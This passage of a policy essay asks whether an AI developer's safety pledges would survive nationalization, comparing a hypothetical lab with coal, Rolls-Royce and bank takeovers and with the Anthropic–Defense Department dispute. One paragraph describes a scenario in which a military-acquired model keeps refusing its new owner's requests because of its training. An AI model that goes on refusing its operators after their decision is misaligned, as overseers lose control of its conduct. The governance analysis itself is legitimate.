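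Foreign customers could also press for the pledges to be kept, much as airlines with Rolls-Royce engines had influence over the new company in 1971. A European hospital group could refuse to renew its contract with a state-owned Larkfield unless the medical tests continued, and Larkfield would have to obey the EU's AI Act to keep selling in Europe. This pressure works only if the owner wants the sales. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and a government that had taken over Larkfield for its cyber weapons might give up the European market. Customers might also leave anyway, as the Cairo Review warns that more intervention by Washington makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to them.

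Writing the pledges into a statute would protect them most reliably. The coal Act let the Board reject imprudent contracts signed shortly before the takeover and gave it a duty to protect its workers' safety. An AI law could do both. Suppose that Larkfield, expecting a takeover, signed a deed promising a charity $1 billion if anyone weakened its release threshold. Congress could cancel the deed with a backdated rule like the coal Act's, pay whatever compensation the Constitution required, and make the threshold a legal duty of the new owner.

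Congress would still have to decide who could enforce the duty. In the Krug-Lewis agreement, the promise that an independent arbitrator could enforce did better than the safety code, which was left to the official responsible for coal production. A duty not to release untested models would be stronger if an outside body could inspect the tests and go to court. If only the agency running Larkfield could enforce it, the agency would have to report its own violations.

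### Why it might drop them

Most AI safety pledges have no counterparty who could demand compensation, and a person whom a future biological weapon might kill cannot show a loss before the attack. Larkfield's published threshold could end without a clause in any law, unlike the Northern Rock covenant. Even a pledge with a counterparty might not survive, since the savings banks in *Winstar* won only money.

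The new owner could amend a pledge instead of breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic's directors weakened the company's promise to pause without a takeover, and state-appointed directors would have the same power. They might also have less to lose by using it, because a national laboratory with a guaranteed budget depends less than a private company on its reputation with customers, employees and investors.

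A government may also object to the pledge itself. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the Department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

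Thayer has a point that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work, and the appeals court took the risk of failure seriously. But Lin found that Anthropic had no way to access a deployed model or enforce its terms by technical means, which she called "a purely contractual limit." If she was right, the terms could have led to a lawsuit but not a sudden shutdown. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

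If a government took over a company because of a usage limit, it would almost certainly remove that limit first. The Cairo Review describes such disputes as a plausible cause of nationalization and expects the state's position to harden once it cannot do without a model. The older takeovers offer no close parallel. British ministers, for example, did not object to the Northern Rock Foundation's work. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic does not show that the government would drop every pledge, since it concerned two military uses and he did not ask the company to release dangerous models to the public.

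David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposed nationalization because he feared it would speed up the merger of corporate and government power and lead to something like China's social credit system. If he is right, a company's limit on using its AI for surveillance protects people better when the company is independent of the state.

Government pressure may lead companies to change their pledges before any takeover. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that sees a competitor lose business over a usage limit may quietly leave that limit out of its next contract, and a government that later nationalized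 the company would then inherit no such limit.

### Where coal, engines and banks are poor guides

A government can copy the files of a trained model, whereas only one operator can run a coal mine at a time. The state could therefore require Larkfield to hand over a copy without otherwise interfering with the company. Larkfield would keep honoring its threshold and its joint pledge, while an agency ran the same model under different rules. None of the five methods of takeover describes this well. It is closest to a compelled order, and a court might require compensation, but the question of who inherits Larkfield's obligations would hardly arise.

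A company can also build part of a safety pledge into a model through training, which it could not do with an aircraft engine. In jhallard's invented scenario, the military obtains Claude without the disputed terms of use, then finds that the model still refuses some requests because Anthropic trained it to. If a receiver sold Larkfield's models, any refusals trained into them would likewise pass to the buyer, even if the buyer took on none of the contracts. The protection would last only until the new owner retrained or replaced the model. Jhallard expects that to be slow and costly if the researchers who know how to do it object.

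An AI takeover would also leave less time to settle disputes. The coal and Rolls-Royce takeovers left a year or two to settle contracts and prices. AI models lose much of their value within months as newer ones appear, according to Schneier and Sanders. A promise about Larkfield's current model could become irrelevant before an arbitrator had heard the first dispute. The new owner's rules for future models would matter more, and inherited contracts seldom cover such models.

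The bank rescues are also misleading because Northern Rock's depositors could withdraw their money, so ministers had to reassure them within days. People who rely on a release threshold can't put that kind of pressure on ministers. The banks' obligations were also mostly money, which the state could pay late, as the old Rolls-Royce eventually paid its subcontractors. If a state-owned Larkfield released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, a later payment would not undo the harm. The Centralia mine is a better comparison, because the rock dust was useful only if someone spread it before the explosion.
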